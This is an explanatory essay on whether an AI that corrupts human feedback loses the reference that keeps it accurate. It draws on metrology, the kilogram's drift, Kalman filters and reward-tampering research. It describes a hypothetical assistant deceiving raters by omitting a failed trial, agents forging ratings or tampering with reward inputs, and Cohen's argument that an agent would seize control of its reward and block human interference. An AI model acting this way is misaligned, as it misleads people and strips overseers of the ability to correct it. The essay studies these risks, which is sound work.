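# Does an AI that corrupts human feedback lose the reference it needs to stay calibrated?

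## What calibration, traceability and drift mean

Many AI systems learn partly from people. Developers train a chatbot on text that people wrote and then on people's ratings of its answers, and a video site ranks its videos by what users clicked on before. *Human signal* means any such data. A system that learns from a human signal can sometimes influence it, for example by persuading raters that a wrong answer is right. *Corruption* of a signal means any influence that makes it stop tracking what it should indicate.

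Metrologists, who study measurement, have long dealt with instruments that are no longer checked against a standard. A balance that nobody checks against a known weight tends to become inaccurate slowly, while its readings look as steady as ever. By analogy, an AI system that corrupts human feedback would damage the standard that kept it accurate, and would then become inaccurate itself. People disagree about whether the analogy holds.

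Suppose an AI assistant answers questions about medical research, and raters have a few minutes to compare each pair of its answers and pick the better one. During training, the assistant starts writing answers that look well supported because they cite two small trials in which a drug worked and leave out the larger trial in which it failed. Approval rises, and the raters come to believe the drug works. Does the assistant also come to misjudge the drug?

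After training has rewarded the output "the drug works" thousands of times, the system may retain no trace of the contrary evidence. Or it may keep that evidence, because leaving out exactly the right trial is easier for a system that still represents what the trial found. In either case, the ratings no longer show whether an answer told the raters what they wanted to know, which is whether the drug works.

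### How human signals enter an AI system

The language model behind such an assistant begins with *pretraining*, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection, much of it written by people. Predicting medical text well takes some knowledge of medicine, so the network learns a great deal about the world, along with the errors those writers shared.

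Ratings come afterwards. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Nobody could rate every answer the system will ever produce, so the developer trains another network, the *reward model*, to estimate how people would rate an answer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and a standard formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

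Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead for A predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices. The scale has no natural zero because only differences between scores matter. Adding five points to every answer's score would not change the predictions.

The developer then trains the assistant by reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the pretrained network. By this stage the raters may no longer be involved. The assistant's training depends on the reward model, which was built from the raters' recorded choices.

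Clicks are a different kind of feedback. A recommender system predicts how likely each user is to click on an item, or how long they will watch it, and uses these predictions to rank items. Users generate this feedback continuously as they use the system, and earlier recommendations affect what they click on next.

A *policy* is whatever selects a system's outputs or actions in a given situation. A *world model* is the part that predicts how things are and what will follow from the system's actions. Some designs keep these in separate components, but in a language model the same network does both jobs, and nobody can simply read off what it represents as true. The assistant's statement that the drug works is an output of its policy and does not establish what its world model contains.

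### The definitions from measurement science

The standard definitions come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The online edition, *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, has separate entries for accuracy, uncertainty, calibration, traceability and drift, although people use several of these words interchangeably in everyday speech.

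JCGM defines *calibration* as having two steps. A laboratory first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to standards of known value, including the uncertainties in both. It then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. If a 100 g standard reads 100.003 g on a balance, the laboratory subtracts 3 mg from later readings near that weight. This doesn't change the balance itself, and the VIM defines adjustment as a separate operation.

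*Traceability* connects a result to something beyond the laboratory. Under JCGM's *metrological traceability* entry, a result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference, and each calibration adds to the uncertainty. The specification of the reference must include when it was used, because a reference can change too. *Metrological Traceability*, a guide by Possolo, Bruce and Watters from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that only results can be traceable, not instruments or laboratories. After NIST calibrates a balance, the owner must still show that the balance was under control when it produced the result, and must re-examine the chain periodically. JCGM notes that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain a mistake.

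*Drift* is a change in an instrument's readings over time that is caused by the instrument itself. JCGM's *instrumental drift* entry excludes changes in the thing measured and in any recognised outside influence. NIST's *Drift* page defines it more simply as a slow change in a gauge's response. A user can't identify drift from the readings alone. If a balance reads 1 mg more each month for the same metal block, either the block is gaining weight or the balance is drifting. The user can find out which by weighing an object of known mass.

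Calibration and traceability do not always require a unit, so they may apply to approval, which has none. Possolo and colleagues allow for measurements of qualities, including those that can only be ranked. For example, a mineralogist places a specimen on the Mohs hardness scale by finding which of ten reference minerals it scratches. Such results cannot be traced to the international system of units, but they can be traced to a reference that the relevant community accepts. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went out to a vote in April 2026, adds calibration and traceability for properties that have categories but no order.

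So metrology can cover ratings in principle, but ratings lack an agreed reference. The reference could be the rater's verdict after five minutes, the verdict the same rater would reach after a week of checking, or whatever serves the rater's interests. For the misleading assistant these differ, and the file contains only the five-minute verdict.

Researchers have done little to connect metrology with AI. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes AI evaluation for making little use of metrology, and points out that AI systems can change internally in ways that nobody observes directly, which would make drift harder to detect than in a balance.

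### How uncertainty accumulates

Suppose a national laboratory calibrates a weight for a commercial laboratory, which calibrates one for a factory, which weighs a part. The three steps have uncertainties of 2, 3 and 6 micrograms (µg). If their errors are independent, the rule in NIST's *Combining uncertainty components* is to square the uncertainties, add the squares and take the square root:

√(2² + 3² + 6²) = √(4 + 9 + 36) = √49 = 7 µg

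The total is less than the plain sum of 11 µg because independent errors partly cancel. Most of it comes from the factory. Even if the national laboratory had no uncertainty, the total would fall only to 6.7 µg.

The square-root rule applies only when errors are independent. JCGM (2008) gives an example in which they are not. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose own uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. The square-root rule gives a total uncertainty of 0.32 ohm. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because if the standard is slightly off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction and their errors don't cancel.

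This is a *shared error*, and comparing the ten resistors with one another would never reveal it, because they would agree. Finding it requires an *independent reference*, one whose errors do not have the same cause. Ten raters who have all read the same misleading answer about the drug have much the same problem. A developer can measure how often they disagree, which gives some indication of carelessness and differences of taste but cannot reveal a false belief that all ten acquired from the assistant.

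Uncertainty is also always relative to a reference. *Mass Metrology Projects* (2022), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), gives the typical uncertainty of the bureau's mass calibrations as 5 µg against the old prototype kilogram and 21 µg against the consensus value.

### Calibrated forecasts

Researchers in machine learning usually mean *probabilistic calibration* when they say "calibration". This is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency, so about 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster makes with 70% confidence come true. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records that a November 2025 workshop on AI saw a need for terminology common to metrology and AI, and the different meanings of "calibration" in the two fields illustrate that need.

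The table shows three invented forecasters over the same 100 days, half of them rainy. The last column is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower values mean more accurate forecasts.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Actual frequency | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.25 |
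| Ben | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.09 |
| | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | |
| Cleo | 99% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.098 |
| | 1% | 50 | 5 | 10% | |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose between days. Ben is calibrated and informative. Cleo is overconfident but sorts the days exactly as well as Ben does, and is far more accurate than Ana. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a poorly calibrated forecaster can still be accurate.

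The two senses of calibration meet in a laboratory's statement of uncertainty. A laboratory that reports 50 µg with a standard uncertainty of 7 µg is making a probabilistic claim. According to NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty*, the true value should lie within 7 µg of the reported one with about 68% confidence, provided the errors are roughly normally distributed and the 7 µg is itself reliable. If the balance has since drifted by 20 µg and the laboratory still reports the old uncertainty, its results are both inaccurate and overconfident. A laboratory that suspected drift could instead report a much wider uncertainty, which would make its results less useful but keep its stated confidence roughly accurate.

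An AI system that loses a reference may become less confident as it becomes less accurate, or its confidence may stay the same. The second case is much more dangerous.

### Manipulating people and replacing them

The assistant in the example manipulates its human raters. Their choices are sincere, but differ from the ones they would make if they knew about the missing trial. A system can also replace the raters. With enough access to its training records, it could enter favourable ratings itself, which is one kind of reward tampering. Developers can also replace the raters by having another model do the rating.

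Forged ratings are easier to correct than ratings from manipulated raters. Forgery leaves the raters' own judgement intact, so a developer who suspects it can ask them directly. Manipulated raters would give the same misled answer if asked again. Long manipulation might even change what people want, and the developer could then no longer consult their original preferences.

Manipulating people may, however, leave a system with better knowledge of them than replacing them would. The system keeps receiving data about the people it manipulates, and it has to predict them well for the manipulation to work. Once it has replaced them, it receives nothing new from them through the feedback channel, and what it already knew about them gets older.

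### Three questions and three positions

To judge whether the system loses its calibration in a case like this, it helps to ask separately whether it becomes less accurate about the world, such as whether the drug works, and whether it becomes less accurate about what people want. The evidence for each comes from different sources. King (2026) remarks in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "nature is honest", meaning that an experiment may be noisy or hard to interpret, but the physical world is not trying to deceive the experimenter. A system that can run experiments, or read their results, can therefore check its beliefs about the drug without relying on the raters. It is much less clear how it could independently check its beliefs about what people want once those people have been misled.

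A system can detect that its feedback signal is corrupt only if something in its data would look different as a result. The corruption matters to the system if it gets in the way of its objective. Forging ratings doesn't hinder a system whose objective is a high recorded rating, but it destroys the best evidence available to a system whose objective is to give people what they want.

There are three main positions on what an AI loses by corrupting human feedback. The first is that the system becomes less accurate, because the human signal helped keep its world model accurate and the model will drift without it. The second is that the system keeps an accurate world model, because it needs one to tamper successfully and has plenty of other evidence to learn from, so it loses nothing that matters by its own objective. The third is that the damage is real but limited to knowledge of what people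 want, for which people are the only source.

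## The case that corrupting the signal costs the system its own accuracy

One argument against corrupting human feedback is that the system would harm itself, because it would lose a check on its own mistakes.

An essay on HackerNoon, a site that publishes contributors' articles about technology, argues explicitly that an AI that suppresses people, or makes them more alike, would remove its own means of correction. The essay treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, as a matter of error detection rather than values. On this view, a system must still be able to find its own mistakes once it is powerful. The essay claims that copying degrades information, that learning needs inputs whose errors are uncorrelated, and that people are currently the best large-scale source of such inputs. The author concludes that AI benefits when people flourish, because independent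 and engaged people provide better information.

The essay doesn't mention measurement science or tampering with feedback, so applying it to a system that corrupts its feedback takes some reconstruction. The full argument would run roughly as follows:

1. A world model becomes less accurate over time unless something corrects it, because the world changes and errors accumulate.
2. A system can find these errors only by comparing its model with a signal whose errors have a different cause.
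3. People are a main source of such signals.
4. When a system corrupts a human signal, the signal's errors start to depend on the system's own output, so the signal stops exposing the system's errors.
5. A system that corrupts its human signals therefore becomes less accurate, probably without noticing.
6. A system competent enough to foresee this would leave the signals intact.

The medical assistant shows how step 4 could work. If the assistant, or a later version of it, treats the misled raters' approval as evidence about the drug, it counts its own claim twice.

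Step 6 also assumes that the system's goals give it a reason to care about accuracy, and whether real agents would act on that reason is a separate question.

*Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, defends part of the argument using Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking reality once someone optimizes hard for it. The post argues that a superintelligence that optimized only its own internal measures could lose touch with the world, and that people with their own objectives might act as an "external anchor". Like the HackerNoon essay, it offers no experiment or proof.

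*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an AI agent evaluating its own work will approve its reasoning more readily than an outside evaluator would, because the model that made a mistake is also the one looking for it. This supports the claim about independent signals, but it is one of the paper's premises rather than an experimental result. Human feedback can also be a poor measurement even when it is independent of the system. The paper notes that a user who writes "this is wrong" may not make clear what is wrong, and that the comment may arrive after the agent has moved on.

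The claim that people are a main source of correction has weaker support. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a self-improving system needs some check not generated from its own current beliefs. But its examples include experiments, interaction with an environment and formal verification (a computer checking a proof or program against exact rules), none of which needs a human rater.

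### The kilogram from 1889 to 2014

The best evidence that a loss of reference can go unnoticed comes from metrology. For 22 years, the BIPM, the laboratory responsible for the world's unit of mass, checked its working weights only against one another and did not notice that all of them were losing mass.

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was by definition the mass of one metal cylinder, the international prototype. Davis (2003) recounts its history in *The SI unit of mass*. Its makers matched it to an older platinum cylinder from the end of the 18th century, which was supposed to have the mass of a litre of water. Measurements in 1939 indicated that the older cylinder had lost about 430 µg in 58 years. Nobody knows how much it had lost before they copied it.

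In 1889 the BIPM distributed about 30 copies of the kilogram prototype to member countries. When it first checked them, between 1899 and 1911, it left the prototype in its vault and compared them with the average of a group of copies that agreed with one another. Based on the results available by the 1920s, the physicist Charles-Édouard Guillaume predicted that the kilogram would remain stable to within 10 µg for 10,000 years.

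A later check, from 1988 to 1992, did use the prototype. Over a century, most of its official copies and many of the national ones had gained about 50 µg relative to it. But a balance gives only the difference between two weights, so the copies might have gained mass or the prototype might have lost it. Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for either. He also could not rule out that all the cylinders were drifting together.

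Under the definition then in force, the prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram, and it would still have been exactly one kilogram if someone had scraped 50 µg off. The mass of everything else, measured in kilograms, would have risen slightly. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) had to specify that the definition meant the prototype's mass just after cleaning and washing, because otherwise the unit would have changed as dirt collected on the prototype.

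Approval could end up in the same position. If a developer defines a good answer as one that raters approve of, then raters who have been misled about the drug still cannot be wrong about which answers are good.

After 1992 the prototype and its six official copies went back into a safe, and the BIPM used ten working standards to calibrate other countries' weights. It regularly compared these standards with one another, and used the ones that seemed most stable to correct the ones that had moved furthest from the group's average. It recognized that this was less reliable than checking against the prototype, and raised its estimate of the uncertainty from 2.3 µg at the end of the 1988–1992 check to 7 µg by 2013.

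In 2014 the BIPM took the prototype out again and found that its own unit of mass was off by 35 µg. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports that every working standard had lost mass, by between 18 and 88 µg. The BIPM had noticed the standards drifting relative to one another but had missed the drift they shared.

Suppose, for example, that three weights lose 30, 35 and 40 µg. Comparing them shows that the first has gained 5 µg relative to the second and 10 µg relative to the third. A laboratory that assumes the average has stayed the same will raise its value for the first weight by 5 µg and lower its value for the third by 5 µg. The three values are now consistent with one another, but all are 35 µg too high. More weighings or a better balance would only make the measured differences more precise.

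The 35 µg error was five times the stated uncertainty. If the errors were normally distributed with that uncertainty, fewer than one in a million would be this large. So the BIPM's results had become both inaccurate and overconfident, even though it had widened its uncertainty to allow for the missing reference.

The offset of 35 µg hardly mattered for most purposes, because the uncertainties that national laboratories declared for one-kilogram calibrations ranged from 28 to 1,850 µg (CIPM, 2015). It did matter for the experiments then under way to measure the Planck constant, and the CIPM recommended correcting their results. The BIPM also undertook to update the certificates it had issued from 2003 to 2013 for one-kilogram standards.

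Laboratories further along the chain could not easily have found the error themselves. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014), for example, describes how the country distributes its unit of mass through a national prototype, K20, and a check standard, K4. If two such weights get their values from the BIPM at about the same time, they share the BIPM's offset, like the ten resistors calibrated against one standard.

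Wear probably caused the drift. The standards that the BIPM used most had lost the most mass. The counts in *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016* (de Mirandés, 2016) add up to about 1,960 weighings for standard 88 and about 300 for standard 9 between 1992 and 2016. In the last few years of that period, standard 88 was still losing mass while standard 9 was stable. The number of weighings did not fully explain the wear, because one balance seemed almost harmless despite very heavy use while another seemed to wear the standards down.

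The prototype itself seems to have fared better. The average difference between it and its six official copies had changed by only 1 µg since the previous check, so the earlier divergence had not continued. But all seven cylinders share a material, a safe and a cleaning method, so their agreement could not rule out a change common to all of them.

The kilogram is good evidence that a reference can be lost without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence about corruption, because nothing had damaged the prototype. The BIPM could recover because the prototype had been out of use for those 22 years. An AI developer could recover in a similar way only if some people, or some records of their judgements, stay beyond the system's influence.

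### Repairing the unit

In 2015 the BIPM reorganized its working standards for mass by how often it uses them. Stock (2021) describes the system in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*. The BIPM uses six standards for routine work, four to ten times a year. It uses three others once a year to check those six, and a final three once every five years, after cleaning and washing, to check the rest. If use wears the standards down, those used most should now lose mass relative to those used least, and the comparison will show it.

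Comparing the groups of standards reveals wear because some groups wear more than others, but it can't reveal a change that affects used and unused standards equally. In 2019 the BIPM washed the three least-used standards and removed about 9 µg of dirt that had collected in storage, which comparing the unwashed standards could not have revealed. Assuming that the routine standards were collecting dirt at the same rate, the BIPM estimated a correction of 1.8 µg a year and told its customers in February 2021.

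Since 20 May 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed numerical value of the Planck constant. In principle, any institute with the right equipment can now make its own kilogram without access to the prototype. One method uses a *Kibble balance*, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that physicists can relate to the Planck constant. Another, the *X-ray crystal density method*, determines how many atoms are in a nearly perfect silicon sphere and adds up their masses. People can now measure the prototype's mass like that of any other object, and it might turn out not to be one kilogram.

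However, independent methods don't always agree. The eight measurements of the Planck constant available in 2017 differed by as much as four times their stated uncertainties. Metrologists therefore decided that countries would share a *consensus value*, based on repeated international comparisons, until the experiments agreed better.

BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* describes the value now in force. Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, between September 2024 and December 2025. Six used Kibble balances, one a variant called a joule balance, and three silicon spheres. Since 1 March 2026, metrologists have assigned the old prototype a mass of 1 kg minus 12 µg, with an uncertainty of 20 µg, so laboratories whose results trace back to it have had to subtract 12 µg per kilogram. The correction is smaller than its uncertainty, so it isn't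 good evidence that the prototype has changed.

The figure of 12 µg is partly a compromise. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, explain that the last three comparisons gave differences of −18.8, −15.2 and −10.7 µg, which average −14.9 µg. The previous consensus value was −7 µg, and the rules limit each change to 5 µg to prevent sudden jumps in the world's mass measurements, so the value moved only to −12 µg. The BIPM's own platinum-iridium weights still link comparisons made years apart.

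*Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the latest comparison, gives a good example of an outside check finding a problem that an internal check missed. China's metrology institute sent the BIPM two weights whose results should have matched but differed by 195 µg. The institute had weighed the suspect weight before and after its trip and found a change of only about 15 µg, and it found nothing wrong when it reviewed its results. Nobody identified the cause, and the institute agreed to withdraw the weight.

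The same report shows that the number of participants can overstate the number of independent checks. Chinese Taipei's institute measured only the surface layer of its silicon sphere. It relied on values traceable to the German institute for the volume, atomic spacing and other properties, so an error in those values would affect both institutes' results. The official average leaves out Chinese Taipei's result, but only because Chinese Taipei isn't a full member of the BIPM.

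### Losing accuracy and losing calibration

The BIPM's unit drifted, and its stated uncertainty became too small. A standard example from estimation theory shows how each of these separate losses arises.

Suppose a system tracks a quantity that changes each day by a random amount with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared deviation from the mean). Each day the system also receives a measurement, whose error is independent and has a variance of 1. The best method for estimating the quantity, the *Kalman filter*, combines the previous estimate with the new measurement and gives more weight to the more reliable one.

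Let *P* be the variance of the system's error just after a measurement. By the next day the quantity has moved, so the variance has grown to *P* + 1. Combining that estimate with a measurement of variance 1 gives:

P_new = (P + 1) / (P + 2)

The variance settles where this step leaves it unchanged:

P² + P − 1 = 0, so P = (√5 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.62

If the measurements stop, the variance grows by 1 each day and reaches 20.6 after 20 days. By then, the typical error has risen from about 0.8 to about 4.5.

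A system that accounts for the loss of its measurements will report the larger variance. It loses accuracy but remains well calibrated, because its 95% range widens from ±1.5 to ±8.9 and still contains the true value 95% of the time.

Suppose instead that the system receives its own predictions back each day and mistakes them for measurements. They appear to confirm its estimate, so the formula still gives a variance of 0.62, but its real error is as large as if it had received nothing. Its reported 95% range is still ±1.5, which now contains the true value only about 27% of the time.

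Exact echoes would look suspicious because real measurements never match predictions perfectly, but echoes could contain a realistic amount of random scatter. The system would then keep adjusting its estimate towards numbers that carry no information. This adds another unit of variance each day, so the estimate becomes less accurate than it would be with no measurements at all.

| What the system receives for 20 days | Actual error variance | Variance it reports |
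|---|---|---|
| Real measurements | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Nothing, and it knows this | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Exact echoes that it takes for measurements | 20.6 | 0.62 |
| Echoes with realistic scatter that it takes for measurements | 40.6 | 0.62 |

A system that loses its reference becomes less accurate, and if it doesn't know the reference is lost, it also becomes miscalibrated. From 1992 to 2014, the BIPM fell between the second and third rows of the table, because it knew it had no direct check and widened its uncertainty, but not by enough.

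Partial corruption does less damage, because even a weak connection to the true value limits the error. If each reading is 90% echo and 10% true value, plus the usual measurement error, the actual variance levels off at about 10.5 instead of growing forever. If each reading is half echo, it levels off at about 1.6. In both cases the system still reports a variance of 0.62.

The example also assumes that the quantity keeps changing, but many quantities don't. Whether a drug works, for example, rarely changes from one year to the next. For a fixed quantity, losing the measurements doesn't make an existing estimate worse. But a system that took echoes for measurements would still grow more and more confident. If its error variance started at 1, it would report a variance of about 0.05 after 20 exact echoes, while the actual figure remained 1.

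For facts that don't change, a system that corrupts its feedback risks overconfidence and misses chances to correct old errors, but its existing knowledge doesn't necessarily become less accurate. Drift is a more serious threat to its knowledge of things that change, such as current events or public opinion.

### Why a system's own output can't replace a measurement

A theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*, gives a more general reason why echoes don't help. It uses *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then:

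I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing data cannot add information about the thing the data came from. Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, and a trial gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The verdict carries about 0.53 bits of information about the drug, out of the one bit needed to settle the question. If someone then copies the verdict into a database and gets it wrong 10% of the time, the entry matches the truth 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits.

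The same reasoning applies to the assistant's raters. Let X be whether the drug works, Y everything the assistant has learned about it, and Z the ratings of people whose only source of information is the assistant. These ratings cannot give the assistant any information about the drug that it didn't already have, no matter how many there are.

Training a model on its own output leads to a similar result. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* points out that if a model is trained on exactly the distribution of text it already produces, no change would lower its training loss. Training therefore doesn't correct its errors. In practice, each generation trains on a finite sample of the previous one's output, and *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the model can get worse while its scores still look fine.

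However, the theorem doesn't support the HackerNoon essay's claim that copying degrades information, because a perfect copy loses nothing and computers routinely make perfect copies. The theorem also limits only how much information a system has, not how well the system uses it. A system's predictions may improve without any new measurement if it reasons about old data and notices a pattern it had missed.

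It also matters whether the raters have any source besides the assistant. A rater who has taken the drug, or treated patients with it, knows something that didn't come from the assistant. As long as some of that knowledge still affects the ratings, they carry new information, just as a reading that is 90% echo still limits the tracking error.

The theorem also applies to signals that don't come from people. Any signal that reaches the system without passing through its own output could add information, including a blood test or a new clinical trial.

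### Can instruments correct one another without a reference?

Some philosophers would object to the idea that accuracy requires a reference. They argue that even physicists have improved their instruments by correcting them against one another.

The argument starts from the *problem of coordination*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains with the example of temperature. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, you need to measure temperature. But to trust a mercury thermometer, you already need to know how mercury expands. The physicist Ernst Mach noted that different fluids expand at different rates, and thought choosing one as the standard was a matter of convention.

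The philosopher Hans Reichenbach took a similar view of length. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes his example of a force that distorts all objects equally when they move. No measuring rod could detect such a force, because the rod would change too. Reichenbach concluded that "a measuring rod keeps its length when moved" is a rule people adopt rather than a fact they discover. Similarly, people had decided that the mass of the old kilogram prototype would not change.

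More recent philosophers think that experiments play a larger role in these choices. Hasok Chang calls the process *epistemic iteration*. People began by judging heat with their bodies. They noticed that fluids seemed to expand when things felt hotter, and built simple devices that showed this. The devices were more consistent than people's sensations, so people began using them to correct what they felt. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but the device shows the opposite. Thermometers with numerical scales came later, and better theories and better thermometers helped improve each other. Each stage relied on the one before it and corrected it, without needing a perfect thermometer to start from.

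Eran Tal makes a related point about modern timekeeping. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom at absolute zero, which no real clock can reach, so metrologists use models of each clock to correct for the difference. They calculate international time afterwards as a weighted average of many atomic clocks, giving more weight to clocks that have matched earlier averages. The system works without a master clock because the corrected clocks remain stable relative to one another.

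An AI system might similarly compare several models, data sets and sensors, and use each to correct the others where they disagree. People would then be one more fallible source of information, and the system could manage without them.

This is a good objection to the view that human feedback is the foundation for everything else, but the argument for preserving feedback requires only that people's errors have different causes from the system's, not that people be infallible. Mutual correction depends on the same condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agreement among inaccurate measurements isn't good evidence of truth if they share a bias. The BIPM's working standards, for example, were corrected against one another for 22 years, and by the end they agreed with one another but were wrong.

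Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, offers a way to tell the difference. Isaac accepts that theory and measurement develop together, but looks for cases where methods with different assumptions give the same number. In the early 20th century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in several unrelated ways. Jean Perrin used the random jiggling of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan used the electric charge on drops of oil, and treated the same jiggling as noise. They got similar values, which would be hard to explain by a mistake in either man's assumptions about his own method.

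Isaac points out, however, that all of these methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption in the way it is for the number. Agreement between methods tests only what they don't share. You can accept this without accepting Isaac's wider conclusion that successful measurements capture objective features of the world.

Five language models trained on much the same text, and on feedback from the same misled raters, are therefore more like the BIPM's working standards than like Perrin and Millikan. Their agreement that the drug works would add little evidence. A new clinical trial would be a much better check, and the assistant might be able to learn from one even after misleading every rater.

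The argument therefore depends most on the claim that people are a main source of independent signals. Experiments can stand in for people on many questions about the physical world, but less easily on questions about people's own lives. No instrument measures what someone wants the way a Kibble balance measures mass. Tal doubts that well-being questionnaires can improve through the kind of iteration that improved thermometers, because deciding what the questionnaires ought to measure is partly an ethical question.

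## The case that a tampering system keeps an accurate world model

People who think a tampering system stays accurate start from the premise that tampering requires knowledge of both the facts the system hides and the people it hides them from. To mislead its raters reliably, the medical assistant has to know which trial to leave out and predict that they won't look for it.

They add that ratings are only one of the system's sources of information. An assistant that can read new papers, search databases and run code can keep learning about drugs even after its ratings become worthless.

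A theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable AI pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. If tampering made a system's world model inaccurate, it would also make the system less dangerous in this sense. But the theorem is about what competent systems do, and doesn't show that a system stays competent after it tampers.

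### What an agent still observes after tampering

What an agent loses depends partly on what it tampers with. In reinforcement learning, a *reward function*, usually a computer program, takes in some information about the world and returns a number for the agent to maximize. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish changing this program from changing its inputs. They count *feedback tampering*, interfering with the human feedback that trains or updates the program, as one way of changing the program.

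They illustrate these with small grids in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. In one grid, the agent's reward at each step is:

reward = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend *d*, the reward for each diamond in the goal area, to be 1 and *r*, the reward for each rock there, to be −1, but the agent can flip either number by standing on a particular tile. An agent that maximizes reward will set both to 1 and push everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks, it then earns 3 per step instead of 1. It still sees where every object is, and it needs that information to push them.

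The same grid allows feedback tampering. The numbers start out wrong, rewarding the agent for rocks and penalizing it for diamonds, and they change to the intended values if the agent visits the user's tile. An agent can avoid this correction by walking around the user. It still sees the grid accurately but doesn't learn what the user wants. The medical assistant is in a similar position, since misleading the raters changes the feedback that trains its reward model but not the trials it has read.

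Tampering with the reward function's input can be more harmful to the agent. In another grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a certain tile to add fake diamonds to this view, like taping pictures to a camera lens. Four fakes give it the highest possible reward but also stop it from seeing which tiles hold real diamonds.

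This happens because the agent and the reward function share a camera. Everitt and colleagues point out that sharing observations gives the agent some reason not to falsify them, and that this reason disappears if their observations are separate. An agent with its own camera could falsify the reward function's observations and still see the grid. Language models are often closer to the second case, because the rater or reward model is given an answer while the system also has the documents behind it.

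Even the shared camera doesn't have to ruin the agent's world model. Adding a fifth fake diamond clears the lens, so training a model to predict future observations encourages it to keep track of the real diamonds while they are hidden. But the agent can't learn about anything that moves in the meantime.

The standard mathematics of planning under uncertainty also separates beliefs from rewards. Suppose an agent can't see the full state of the world and assigns a probability *b*(*s*) to each possible state *s*. After it takes action *a* and observes *o*, it updates these probabilities as follows:

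b_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

*T* is the probability that the action leads from state *s* to state *s*′, and *O* is the probability of the observation in the new state. The formula contains no reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adds to such a model an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can then satisfy five standard criteria for accepting shutdown and correction in every such environment. The action does not change *T* or *O*, so an agent that has tampered can update its beliefs as well as it could before.

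However, this separation is an assumption of the model. An agent that also uses reward as evidence about the world, as the assistant would if it treated approval as evidence about the drug, would have to include the reward in *o*. Tampering would then affect its beliefs unless it accounted for the tampering. And once the reward is constant, it no longer depends on whether the agent's beliefs are right, so it gives the agent no incentive to keep them accurate.

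### Tampering as a result of accurate beliefs

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent might tamper with its reward because it had correctly worked out where that reward comes from.

Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number and gives it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number that the camera sees. The two have always been equal, so the agent can't tell from past data which explanation is right.

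The agent could find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper. If the agent wanted to maximize its reward from then on, it would try to gain permanent control of what the camera sees and would stop people from interfering.

In the interview, Cohen goes through five assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
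2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will test a hypothesis if the answer is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out almost certain that the reward depends on the box rather than the camera.
4. It can test this cheaply.
5. It is possible for the agent to take control of its reward.

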